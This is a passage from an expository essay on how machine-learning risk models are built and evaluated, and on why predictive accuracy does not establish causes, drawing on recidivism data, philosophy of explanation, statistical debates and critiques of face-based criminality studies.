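# Predictive accuracy and causal knowledge: what machine learning can and cannot show about social outcomes

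## How a risk model is built, and what its accuracy measures

A risk model is a statistical rule that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate the chance that something will later happen to them. The number or category it produces is called a risk score. Courts use risk models to estimate the chance of a new arrest, lenders to estimate the chance of default, and schools to find pupils who may drop out. Events like these are social outcomes, which depend on police, banks and teachers as well as on the person concerned. Risk models are now common in American criminal justice. *National Institute of Justice's Forecasting Recidivism Challenge* (Wilson, Lowder and colleagues, 2022) cites counts of at least 19 risk assessment systems in correctional use, another 47 built for local use, and 18 states that had adopted such tools for sentencing.

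Older scores were often short checklists that experts wrote by hand. In machine learning, a computer program fits the rule to past cases.

### Learning from past cases

A risk model is built from a table with one row per person. Most columns hold features, the recorded facts that the model uses as input, such as age, number of earlier arrests or employment. One column holds the recorded outcome, the event that the model's builders want to forecast. This outcome has to be something that an office records, so it may differ from the event people care about. Arrest records, for example, omit unsolved burglaries and include arrests of people who did nothing. This is one reason why the validity of a score needs separate treatment.

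*NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset* (Mohler, 2024) describes a real table of this kind from the state of Georgia. The table covers 25,835 people who left prison for parole supervision between 2013 and 2015. It has 54 columns, and the recorded outcomes are arrests within one, two and three years.

Suppose, as a simpler case, that a jail releases 1,000 people and police later rearrest 300 of them. The only feature recorded at release is whether the person had moved house in the past year.

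| | Released | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Share rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved house | 500 | 210 | 290 | 42% |
| Did not move | 500 | 90 | 410 | 18% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The 30% in the bottom row is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. Without any features, a model can only give everyone the same number, and the best choice is 30%. With the one feature, it can give two numbers, and the best two are 42% for movers and 18% for the rest. The best numbers are those that minimize the sum of squared errors over these 1,000 cases. Each error is the difference between the prediction and the outcome, coded as 1 for a rearrest and 0 for no rearrest. Learning, in this example, is only choosing the numbers that would have produced the least error in the past.

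COMPAS, a commercial questionnaire used in American courts and prisons, includes a question about how often the person has moved in the last twelve months. According to Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009), the answer counts towards the scales for missing court dates and for "criminal opportunity". The scale for general recidivism, meaning any new offence, uses other items, chiefly criminal history, work and schooling, and drug problems.

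Larger models work the same way, with more features and finer groups. Wilson and colleagues entered a forecasting contest on the Georgia data with boosted decision trees. This method adds up many small sets of yes-or-no splits, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Their model for the first year had 48 trees, each at most three splits deep. For the later years they also built a combined feature by hand, marking people who had failed more than a tenth of their drug tests, worked less than half the time and moved more than once. The team never calculated statistical significance, because the contest gave no credit for it.

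### Holding cases back

A model's accuracy on the cases used to build it is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. For example, a list of the 1,000 names with each person's outcome would be right every time about those people and useless for predicting anyone else's outcome. The two-number rule above can memorise little in this way, but a model with 54 columns can memorise much more, since almost everyone is unique when enough features are combined. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) state in *Model validation in machine learning* that training performance cannot serve as an estimate of future performance, because the model has already adapted to the training observations.

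So modellers split the table. They fit the model on one part, the training data, and score it on another, the holdout data. For the Georgia contest, the National Institute of Justice released records for a random 70% of the people, outcomes included, as *NIJ's Recidivism Challenge Training Dataset* (2021). It released the remaining 30% in a separate file, *NIJ's Recidivism Challenge Test Dataset1* (2021), with the outcomes to be forecast removed so that entrants could not fit their models to them.

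In symbols, call the model f, a person's features x and the recorded outcome y. Let ℓ be whatever penalty applies when the prediction f(x) misses y. The holdout error is the average penalty over the n people held back:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The quantity of interest is the expected error, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over everyone the same source might supply. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that together allow the average error on the holdout data to be used as an estimate of the expected error: the holdout data played no part in building the model, the cases are independent draws from one unchanging population, and there are enough cases.

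The more people are held back, the more precise the measured accuracy. With 300 people, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way; with the 7,750 or so people in the Georgia holdout, the margin is about one point. The people held back must also be independent of the training data. If the jail releases the same man three times and two of his records are in the training data, the third doesn't test how well the model predicts outcomes for new people. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings, where 600 segments from 30 people count as only 30 cases if the claim is about new people. They add that data mixed from several centres cannot support a claim about a new centre unless whole centres were held back. Likewise, a risk model tested on data mixed from several counties cannot support a claim about a new county unless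 whole counties were held back.

The first condition is the easiest to break without noticing. A team that checks fifty versions of its model against the holdout data and keeps the best has used those data to build the model, even though it fitted no version to them. The usual remedy is cross-validation inside the training data. Wilson and colleagues split their training data into four parts, fitted the model on three and checked it on the fourth, then rotated the parts and averaged the results. They did this for 20,000 combinations of settings before choosing one. Cross-validation also guards against a lucky split. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives this as its reason for using five rotating parts instead of a single 80:20 split.

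### Several figures under one name

"Accuracy" can refer to several measures, and the same model can score well on one and poorly on another. To keep the arithmetic to one table, suppose that the jail's next 1,000 releases, which were not used to fit the model, produce exactly the same counts as before. The figures below are then holdout figures.

In the narrow sense, accuracy is the share of people whom a yes-or-no forecast gets right. Forecasting rearrest for every mover and for nobody else is right about 210 movers and 410 non-movers, or 62% of the 1,000 people. Forecasting no rearrest for everyone is right 700 times, or 70%, even though it ignores the only useful information on file. The rarer the outcome, the higher the accuracy of forecasting that it will never happen. If 3% of borrowers default, forecasting no defaults is 97% accurate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models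 to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of accuracy as a measure in medicine. Because the rearrest rates for movers and non-movers, 42% and 18%, are both below one half, a rule that forecasts rearrest only where it is more likely than not would flag nobody. Its accuracy would be the same as that of having no model, although the model has identified a group with more than twice the rearrest rate of the other.

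The AUC, short for "area under the curve", does measure that separation. It is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, with ties counting half. Pairing each of the 300 rearrested people with each of the 700 others gives 210,000 pairs. In 86,100 of them (210 × 410), only the rearrested person is a mover, so the ranking is right. In 26,100 (90 × 290), only the other person is a mover, so the ranking is wrong. The remaining 97,800 are ties. The AUC is therefore (86,100 + 48,900) / 210,000, or about 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

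R² measures how close predictions are to actual outcomes, while the AUC measures how well they rank people. R² is the share of squared error that the model removes, compared with predicting the average for everyone. If all 1,000 people are given a prediction of 30%, the squared errors add up to 210. The model's predictions of 42% or 18% reduce that total by 14.4, to 195.6, so R² is about 0.07. When it is calculated on new cases, as here, it is called out-of-sample R². An AUC of 0.64 sounds like a modest success and an R² of 0.07 like a near failure, but both describe the same predictions for the same people. The R² is low because every actual outcome is a 0 or a 1, and predictions of 0.18 and 0.42 are far from either.

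The predictions can still be accurate as probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among people given a risk of 42%, about 42% go on to have the outcome, and the invented model meets this standard exactly. A model can lose its calibration without ranking people any differently. Dividing both of the invented model's risks by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.64 but make the stated risks far too low. Real models can have a milder form of this problem. Van Calster and colleagues used data from 894 women to test a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignancies than its probabilities implied.

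The F1 score, common in machine learning papers, is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged people who have the outcome (42% for movers) and the share of people with the outcome who were flagged (210 of 300, or 70%). Here it is 0.53, but it rises to 0.68 if "not rearrested" is treated as the event to detect, even though the predictions are the same. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their tests. The first test requires that correct probabilities give the best expected score, and the second requires that a measure either be purely statistical or account properly for the consequences of mistakes.

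None of the figures above includes those harms. Flagging the movers correctly predicts 210 rearrests and wrongly flags 290 people, about 1.4 for each rearrest predicted. That ratio may be acceptable if a flag leads to a telephone reminder, but it seems much harder to justify if it leads to another month in a cell. For the ovarian model, a commonly recommended cut-off of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer treated. Van Calster and colleagues therefore hold that no AUC is high enough by itself to make a model "useful".

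### Correlation, intervention and cause

The calculations so far use only a correlation, a tendency of two recorded facts to occur together, and don't depend on why movers are rearrested more often. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use the familiar example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because of hot weather. Hot weather is a confounder, a factor that influences both and so makes them correlate. An intervention is an action that sets something to a chosen value from outside, such as closing every ice cream shop in town. Its causal effect is the difference between the outcome with the action and what would have happened without it, which is zero for the effect of closing the shops on the crime rate.

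A mechanism is the set of parts and steps through which a cause produces its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* quotes an early definition from Glennan (1996), which describes a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts. If moving house did lead to arrests, one mechanism might be that a court summons goes to the old address, the person misses the hearing, and the court issues a warrant.

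The notation keeps observation and action apart. Let X be whether a person moved and Y whether police rearrested that person.

- P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the share rearrested among people who did in fact move. The table gives it: 42%.
- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the share that would be rearrested if something made everyone move. The table does not give it.

The average causal effect is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). The gap in the table, 42% minus 18%, is P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0). Moving could cause all 24 points of that gap. It could also cause none of them, for instance if losing a job leads people both to move and to get arrested.

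The two differences can even have opposite signs. Pearl and colleagues work through a drug trial with 700 patients in which 78% of those who took the drug recovered, against 83% of those who did not. Split the patients by sex and the drug comes out ahead in both groups: 93% against 87% among men, 73% against 69% among women. Women recovered less often whatever they took, and most of the people who took the drug were women. If sex is the only confounder, the remedy is to work out the recovery rate within each sex and weight the results by each sex's share of all patients:

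P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z of the confounder Z

Adjusting for Z gives 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it, a gain of five percentage points where the raw comparison showed a loss. The formula is correct only when Z covers the confounding, which cannot be determined from the data alone. If Z is something the drug changes, such as blood pressure measured afterwards, adjusting for it gives the wrong answer. A randomised experiment avoids the problem because chance decides who gets the drug, so no confounder can influence who receives it.

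For some purposes, the observed share is the right quantity. A probation office that wants to predict how many of next year's movers will be rearrested needs the 42%, not the do-version, provided that next year resembles this one. A good holdout figure directly supports this kind of forecast. A separate question is whether it also supports other claims, such as that moving leads to arrest or that help with the rent would prevent one.

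## Prediction and explanation as different aims of a model

The jail's table can forecast how many of next year's movers police will rearrest, but it does not show why police will rearrest them. Philosophers of science have argued for decades over whether predicting an event is different from explaining it. Most early participants in the debate held that the two differ only in whether they come before or after the event.

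### One logical form for both

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument whose premises are general laws and statements of particular conditions, and whose conclusion describes the event. In its opening example, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury falls before it rises. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury falls. The mercury then warms and expands more than the glass did. Anyone who knows the laws of heat conduction and thermal expansion, and that the thermometer went into hot water, can deduce both movements.

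Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the derivation must need at least one general law. The premises must also be testable by experiment or observation, and they must be true.

An argument that meets these conditions is also a prediction if someone works through it before the event. Hempel and Oppenheim call the difference between explanation and prediction "pragmatic", meaning that it depends only on whether people have the premises before or after the event. This symmetry thesis sets a demanding standard for explanation. A burst tyre at high speed doesn't fully explain why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that fact alone. They apply the same standard to a social example, the fall in cotton prices in the autumn of 1946, which was so steep that the exchanges in New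 York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers traced the fall to one large speculator who began to sell and to smaller ones who panicked. Hempel and Oppenheim consider this account incomplete because it relies on regularities in how people protect their money that nobody can yet state precisely.

Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, splits the thesis into the claims that every explanation could have served as a prediction and that every prediction could serve as an explanation. The best-known counterexamples are to the second claim. Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever a barometer drops sharply. We can then deduce a storm this afternoon from that law and this morning's reading, and the deduction meets all four conditions. But the reading does not explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. Similarly, sailors before Newton could forecast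 the tides from the moon without knowing why the sea rose.

The flagpole example shows that the direction of the argument matters too. If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ. The same law gives h = s × tan θ, so we can calculate either length from the other. At 45 degrees, for example, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. Only the pole's height explains the shadow's length, but deductive logic can't show this because both calculations are equally valid. By 1965 Hempel himself regarded it as an open question whether every prediction is an explanation.

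The claim that every explanation could have been a prediction holds for explanations based on strict laws, where it means only that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it fails for explanations based on probabilities. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, occurs only in people whose syphilis went untreated, but only about a quarter of them develop it. Untreated syphilis explains a case of paresis, although the best forecast for any one infected person is that they won't develop it. Salmon points out that this example counts only against a version of the claim that covers statistical explanation, which Hempel and Oppenheim had set aside in 1948. That is the version that matters for social outcomes, since no strict law connects a person's record to an arrest.

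Hempel's later account of statistical explanation required the premises to make the event highly probable, but adding another true premise can make the same event improbable. Most patients with a streptococcus infection recover quickly on penicillin, so the treatment seems to explain John Jones's quick recovery. But if his strain resists penicillin, a quick recovery is improbable even with the treatment. This difficulty doesn't arise for valid deductions, which no added premise can overturn. It does arise for risk scores, since a mover's 42% risk might fall to 15% once the file also shows a steady job.

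### What causal accounts require

In Salmon's first alternative, from 1971, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes it, an explanation is a set of statistical facts rather than an argument. It divides a population into groups, gives the probability of the outcome in each, and states which group the person belongs to. The division is finished only when no further factor would change any of the probabilities. This excludes irrelevant facts. It is true that men who take their wives' birth control pills do not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain this because they make no difference to the probability among men. The account also does not require the outcome to be highly probable, so untreated syphilis can explain paresis.

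Salmon tried to define explanation in purely statistical terms. The result closely resembles the output of a risk model and has the same limitation. If A causes B and B causes C, the three can show exactly the same pattern of dependence as when B causes both A and C. Records of barometer readings, air pressure and storms could therefore fit a world in which the reading changes the pressure, which then brings the storm. Salmon later gave up the attempt.

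In his 1984 replacement, explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and collisions that led to it. A moving baseball counts as a causal process because a scuff on its surface travels with it, but a shadow doesn't, because a change to its shape at one point disappears unless someone keeps renewing it. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock objected in 1995 that a billiard ball carries chalk marks as well as momentum, and only the momentum explains where the next ball goes. The birth control pills are also still a problem. They dissolve and enter the man's bloodstream, so an unbroken physical process connects them to his body, even though they are irrelevant to the outcome.

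James Woodward's account (2003) starts from interventions instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), C causes E on this view if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An explanation must also answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Lengthening the flagpole would lengthen its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving a lamp would not change the pole. Pushing the barometer's needle down would not bring a storm. If the man stopped taking the pills, he would still not become pregnant. The do-notation describes the effects of such interventions. Because the account does not require a physical process like the collision of billiard balls, it applies to loans and arrests as readily as to physics. It also allows a causal rule to hold only within limits. For example,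 a spring pulls back in proportion to its extension, but not if it is stretched too far.

We can know that an intervention works without knowing how it works. Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), analyse a mechanism as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. A mechanistic explanation of a nerve impulse names the cell membrane, its channels and the charged particles on either side, and gives the order in which the channels open and close. A randomised trial can establish that a drug cures a disease without revealing the mechanism. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a general law may not reveal the mechanism either. The ideal gas law, for example, describes how gases expand when heated without showing why.

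Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Craver considers a celebrated model of the nerve impulse only a sketch because it does not specify how the ion channels work at the molecular level. Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. In the invented example of people who moved, the jail's table contains none of the steps that might lead from a misdirected summons to an arrest.

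### Two cultures of statistics

Statisticians faced the same division when choosing how to build models. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) describes nature as a box that takes in features and produces outcomes. Members of what Breiman called the data modelling culture assume a form for the inside of the box, such as a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. They estimate the weights, check that the model fits, and use the weights to draw conclusions about nature. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the inside as unknown, look for any rule that predicts the outcomes well, and test it on new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modelling culture and thought their reliance on data models had led to irrelevant theory and doubtful scientific conclusions.

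Breiman's main complaint was that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model, and they describe nature only if the model resembles it. The usual checks of fit are too weak to show that it does. Suppose a researcher wants the best five features out of 30 for a regression. There are 142,506 ways to choose five, and many of them may fit almost equally well but lead to different conclusions about which features matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

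*Statistical Science* printed the paper with comments from four statisticians. David Cox objected that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by a tenth. Accuracy on held-back cases from the old conditions gives little assurance that such predictions will be right. Bradley Efron wrote that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. A post office can use any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but most statistical studies ultimately aim to identify causes. Emanuel Parzen thought that statistics had more than two cultures, and Bruce Hoadley drew on his experience of building credit scores. In a rejoinder, Breiman denied having traded understanding for accuracy. He said he wanted reliable information about how features relate to outcomes, and that a model that predicts badly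 is a poor source of such information.

Breiman's point is a strong objection to a regression that nobody has tested on new cases. But it does not answer Cox, because a model may describe the relation between X-rays and cancer in existing records very accurately and still wrongly predict the effect of a policy change.

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Galit Shmueli (2010) argued that the two aims call for different choices at nearly every stage of a study. Someone building an explanatory model starts from a causal theory and picks variables to represent its concepts. A predictive model needs only features that are associated with the outcome and available at the time of the forecast. A failed drug test during parole might help to explain a later arrest, but a model that scores people on the day of release cannot use it. The aims also differ in which kind of error matters most, so the true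 model sometimes predicts less accurately than a false one.

### When a false model predicts better

Let f(x) be the true average outcome for people with features x, and let f̂(x) be a model's prediction after training on one random sample. The expected squared error for a new person with features x is then

E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

The term σ² is noise, the variation in outcomes among people with identical features, and no model that uses only those features can reduce it. The middle term is the squared bias, where bias is how far the prediction would be off on average across many training samples. The last term, the variance, measures how much the prediction would vary from one training sample to the next. The three terms simply add up because the new person's noise is independent of the training sample, so the cross-products average to zero.

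Researchers who want to explain an outcome will try to remove bias, since a biased model misstates how the outcome depends on its causes. If they only want to predict the outcome, they will try to minimize total error, and will accept some bias if it reduces the error from variance by more than it adds.

Suppose that exam scores depend strongly on teaching, X₁, and very slightly on sleep, X₂:

Y = 0.5 X₁ + 0.05 X₂ + noise

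The two causes are uncorrelated, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. With data on 100 pupils, a researcher can fit the true model, which includes both causes, or a false one that leaves out sleep (X₂). Leaving out sleep makes the prediction wrong by 0.05 × X₂, which adds an average squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025 because X₂ has variance 1. But the researcher no longer has to estimate the coefficient for sleep, and that estimate has a variance of about 1/100 = 0.01. Dropping a real cause therefore adds 0.0025 to the average squared error and removes about 0.01.

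| Pupils in the training data | Expected error, true model | Expected error, sleep left out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0200 | 1.0125 |
| 400 | 1.0050 | 1.0050 |
| 10,000 | 1.0002 | 1.0026 |

The figures are approximate. The false model's advantage depends on the amount of data. With 400 pupils the two models predict equally well, and with 10,000 the true one predicts better. Shmueli lists the conditions that favour leaving out a real cause: very noisy data, a small coefficient, a small sample, and strongly correlated features. Data about social outcomes often meet several of these conditions.

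The two models in the table differ very little as forecasts, but they have quite different implications for action. A school that took the smaller model as an explanation would wrongly conclude that sleep has no effect on exam scores.

In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) gives that name to the mistake of using a model tuned for prediction as an explanation without considering how the tuning may have made it a worse one. The LASSO, a common tool for such tuning, is a form of regression that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. This tends to improve prediction even when most of the true effects are not zero. Psychologists also use the LASSO to draw networks of symptoms, in which a line joins two symptoms if the estimated connection between them is not zero after shrinking. A network with few lines is weak evidence that the symptoms have few connections,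 because the method tends to produce such networks even when there are many, especially in small samples.

A feature's usefulness to a predictive model can also mislead. Del Giudice notes that some features contribute more than others merely because researchers measured them with less error. A lender's model might rely more on a recorded bank balance than on job security only because the balance is measured more accurately.

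In models with more adjustable numbers than training cases, variance can rise and then fall again as the model grows, so that bias and variance are both low. Del Giudice accepts that such a model may represent the phenomenon accurately, but in a form too complex for anyone to understand. The usual tools for interpreting it show how the model arrives at its predictions, not how the outcome comes about. A conclusion reached through the fallacy can still be right. If only a few causes matter, the LASSO may well find them, and a researcher who argues separately that only a few matter has not committed the fallacy.

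### Prediction without theory

In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, argued that with enough data "correlation is enough", and that science could advance without coherent models or mechanistic explanations. His main evidence was Google's success in ranking web pages and matching advertisements to them without a theory of why people link or click.

Those examples support only the narrower claim that a firm can do without the reason for a correlation when the conditions of use stay close to the conditions of training. A search company faces the same task every day, sees quickly whether people click, and can refit its rules when they stop working. The claim does not cover Cox's X-ray example or any decision to change one of the features. More data would not help in those cases. With a million barometer readings, we could estimate the correlation with storms very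 precisely, but moving the needle would still not change the weather.

Pardo-Guerra (2026), in *Machine Demons*, argues that enthusiasm for machine learning in social science mixes up two older ambitions. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being that knew every particle's position and every law of motion, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Auguste Comte, who coined the word "sociology", gave up the search for ultimate causes and looked only for regularities, by which he meant stable relations of succession and similarity. According to Pardo-Guerra, machine learning finds regularities of Comte's kind, which researchers then describe as if they were forces. One example is a model that forecasts incarceration rates from neighbourhood characteristics.

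Pardo-Guerra also argues that no amount of data will make a predictive science of society possible. Unlike the mass of a stone, social categories such as class and race vary between countries and change as people use them. The labels a model learns from already contain someone's judgement about what counts as a correct answer. And a pattern becomes knowledge only when a community of researchers can interpret it.

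These reasons differ in strength. Labels embody judgements, which is a serious problem for any model trained on arrests, and adding more arrests to the data does not remove it. Shifting categories limit how far and for how long a model will work, but researchers can measure those limits by testing it in new places and later years. The point about interpretation concerns what a prediction means to researchers, and a forecast can be accurate before anyone understands it. The essay makes a good case that regularities are not mechanisms, but a weaker one that better prediction is unattainable.

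### Explanations that nobody tests

In *Prediction and Explanation in Social Systems*, Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Duncan Watts (2017) argue that social scientists have long preferred accounts with an appealing causal story and have often ignored whether those accounts predict anything. They therefore dispute the suggestion, sometimes made by critics of purely predictive work, that explanatory social scientists already know the causes. They want researchers to standardise how they evaluate predictions and to work out how predictable a given outcome can be. They also hold that accuracy and interpretability complement each other, so a good explanation should have both.

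Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, make a similar criticism of their own field. They argue that psychology has produced intricate theories of mental mechanisms with little or unknown ability to predict behaviour. The problem is partly that researchers fit a model and judge it on the same people. A regression fitted to 100 people with 20 features unrelated to the outcome will on average "explain" about 20% of the variance in that data, because the expected R² is 20/99. On new people its R² would typically be below zero, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. The gap widens if a researcher tries several analyses and reports the best one.

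Their remedy is to borrow holdout tests, large samples and deliberate simplification from machine learning, and to treat prediction as the main measure of success. Del Giudice grants that psychology could gain from this but warns that a field which rewards only prediction will accumulate the biased models described above. The two positions are largely compatible. A failed prediction can show that an explanation fitted only the data used to develop it, provided the outcome was predictable at all, but a successful prediction does not establish which of several explanations is right.

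The proviso about predictability matters, because a theory can predict poorly for two reasons. It may have missed something, or the outcome may be mostly noise. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, use a predictive model to separate these. They compare the theory's error with that of a crude baseline and with the lowest error that anyone could reach using the same features:

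completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

If the baseline's error is 100, the theory's is 60 and the lowest possible is 50, the theory removes only 40% of the baseline's error but is 80% complete, because no model could remove more than 50%. Nobody knows the lowest possible error directly, so researchers estimate it with a flexible method that has no theory in it. Where many people have answered the same question, researchers can use the average answer as the prediction.

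One of their tests uses experiments that ask people what sure sum they would value as highly as a given lottery. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and feel losses more keenly than gains, is around 95% complete on this problem, so further work with the same features could improve predictions only slightly. Theories of how people make up "random" sequences of coin flips capture only a small part of what a theory-free method can predict, so a better theory could improve predictions more there.

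The measure depends on which features are recorded. With only one recorded fact about each released prisoner, no rule can predict better than the invented model's 42% and 18%, so any theory that yields those two numbers is 100% complete, even though its R² is 0.07. A theory in which moving leads to arrest through missed summonses would score 100%, and so would one in which job loss causes both the move and the arrest. Yet help with the rent would prevent some arrests under the first theory and none under the second.

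## Why an accurate prediction does not show a cause

Rival causal theories can make identical predictions, but researchers often treat accuracy as evidence about causes. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) collects examples from research on faces. In one, a team trained a neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable numbers, to predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from their photographs. The team took its success as a sign that the link between faces and personality had a biological basis.

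Written out in full, the inference from accuracy to cause has three premises:

1. The measured accuracy is real, so the model would predict new cases from the same source about as well.
2. The accuracy reflects something about the people studied, and not the way someone collected the data.
3. Only a causal link from the feature to the outcome would produce it.

The conclusion that the feature causes the outcome follows from the three premises, but the third is false as a general rule. Researchers can check the first two, which are often true, but passing both checks does not prove that the feature causes the outcome.

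### Accuracy that comes from leakage

Accuracy measured on held-out data can be wrong even when the modeller meant to follow the rules. A common reason is data leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define as a spurious relationship between features and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship is absent from the cases the scientific claim is about, so the measured accuracy is usually too high. Kapoor and Narayanan identified 22 reviews, from 17 fields, that each reported leakage and together listed 294 affected papers. They regard the 294 as a lower bound because most reviewers had read only the papers and not the code.

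Sometimes information passes between the training data and the holdout data. Suppose a modeller has few rearrests to learn from and copies those rows to balance the table. If the modeller does this before splitting the data, copies of the same row can end up in both sets. The model is then tested on cases it was trained on, which inflates its measured accuracy. In other cases, a feature reveals the outcome. One study of high blood pressure used blood pressure medication as a feature, which makes prediction trivial for patients already on the drugs and doesn't help with new patients. The holdout cases can also differ from the people the claim is about. A model for diagnosing autism will look more accurate in a study that leaves out borderline cases than it would be in a clinic, because those cases are the hardest to diagnose.

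Kapoor and Narayanan reanalyzed research on civil war forecasting. Political scientists forecast civil wars from facts such as national income, poverty and form of government, and several papers had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old weighted-sum method. Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers, 12 of which forecast civil war, tested the forecasts on held-back data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and those four were the only ones that claimed complex models performed better.

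One team had filled in missing values in the training and holdout data together, two had wrongly reused a data set whose missing values were already filled in, and one had used proxies for the outcome as features. The usual methods for filling in a missing value estimate it from the other columns. If the outcome is one of those columns, the feature ends up containing some information about the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth the gap in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

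Another of the 12 papers reported an AUC of 0.85, but its holdout data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, too few for a precise estimate. Kapoor and Narayanan put the 95% interval at 0.66 to 0.95.

All of these errors are avoidable. Contests that withhold the outcomes from entrants, like the one on the Georgia parole data, prevent the most common kinds of leakage. A risk model's measured accuracy can therefore be real.

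### Faces, photographs and criminal records

Even a clean holdout test cannot show why two groups in the data differ. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) report an experiment on face photographs and reply to its critics. They gathered 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without facial hair or scars. Of these, 730 came from police sources and showed wanted suspects and other men labelled as criminals, and the other 1,126 came from the web. Their best model, a neural network, told the two groups apart with 89.51% accuracy, compared with 61% for labelling every man a non-criminal. The original paper presented this as evidence for "the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality".

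Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that if all the photographs labelled criminal come from the police and all the others come from the web, any consistent difference between the two sources coincides perfectly with the label. To demonstrate the problem, they took mugshots from one public collection and faces from another, trained a simple model on 60% of the pictures and tested it on the rest. It reached 95.86% accuracy. But the model had learned to distinguish the two collections, and when they gave it 689 photographs from a third, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, it labelled 63% of them criminal.

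Wu and Zhang had anticipated part of this. They cropped the pictures to the face, evened out the brightness and, in one test, added enough visual noise to hide any trace of a particular camera. The network's accuracy fell to 76.88%, still well above 61%. When they assigned the labels at random, average accuracy dropped to 48%. This seems a fair answer to Andrews and colleagues, who object that nobody can control for overfitting with fewer than 2,000 pictures. But random labels remove both the link between label and face and the link between label and source, so the test cannot show which link the model had used.

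The sources might also differ in ways other than the cameras used. According to Wu and Zhang, the police pictures were government-issued identity photographs, while most of the others were portraits that organisations such as estate agents and law firms took for their websites. People tend to look pleasant in a portrait meant for customers. Three measurements separated the groups especially well: the curve of the upper lip, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and the angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. A slight smile changes the first and third. When critics suggested the model was detecting smiles, Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, though they did find those faces somewhat more relaxed. Wu and Zhang also acknowledged they had no data on the men's social and economic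 position, and guessed that accuracy would drop if they could control for it. About half of the non-criminals had university degrees.

In their reply, they deny that they inferred a cause from a correlation, and they oppose any practical use of the model. They assume a crime rate of 0.36%. Out of 100,000 men, the model would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and 6,975 of the other men, so a flagged man would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal.

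Bowyer and colleagues go further and argue that no such model could ever work, because nothing about planning a crime, committing it or being convicted of it changes a face in a distinctive way. Their argument seems to me to rule out too much.

Poverty and poor health can affect how a person's face looks and raise the chance of a conviction, so a face might carry some information about convictions without either causing the other. Bowyer and colleagues cite a study that took all its photographs from one source, in which people guessed slightly better than chance. They also propose a more convincing design, which would compare pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record.

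### Two worlds behind one table

Suppose the accuracy is real and the data collection is sound. In the jail's table, police rearrested 42% of the people who had moved house and 18% of the rest. At least two different causal explanations fit those figures.

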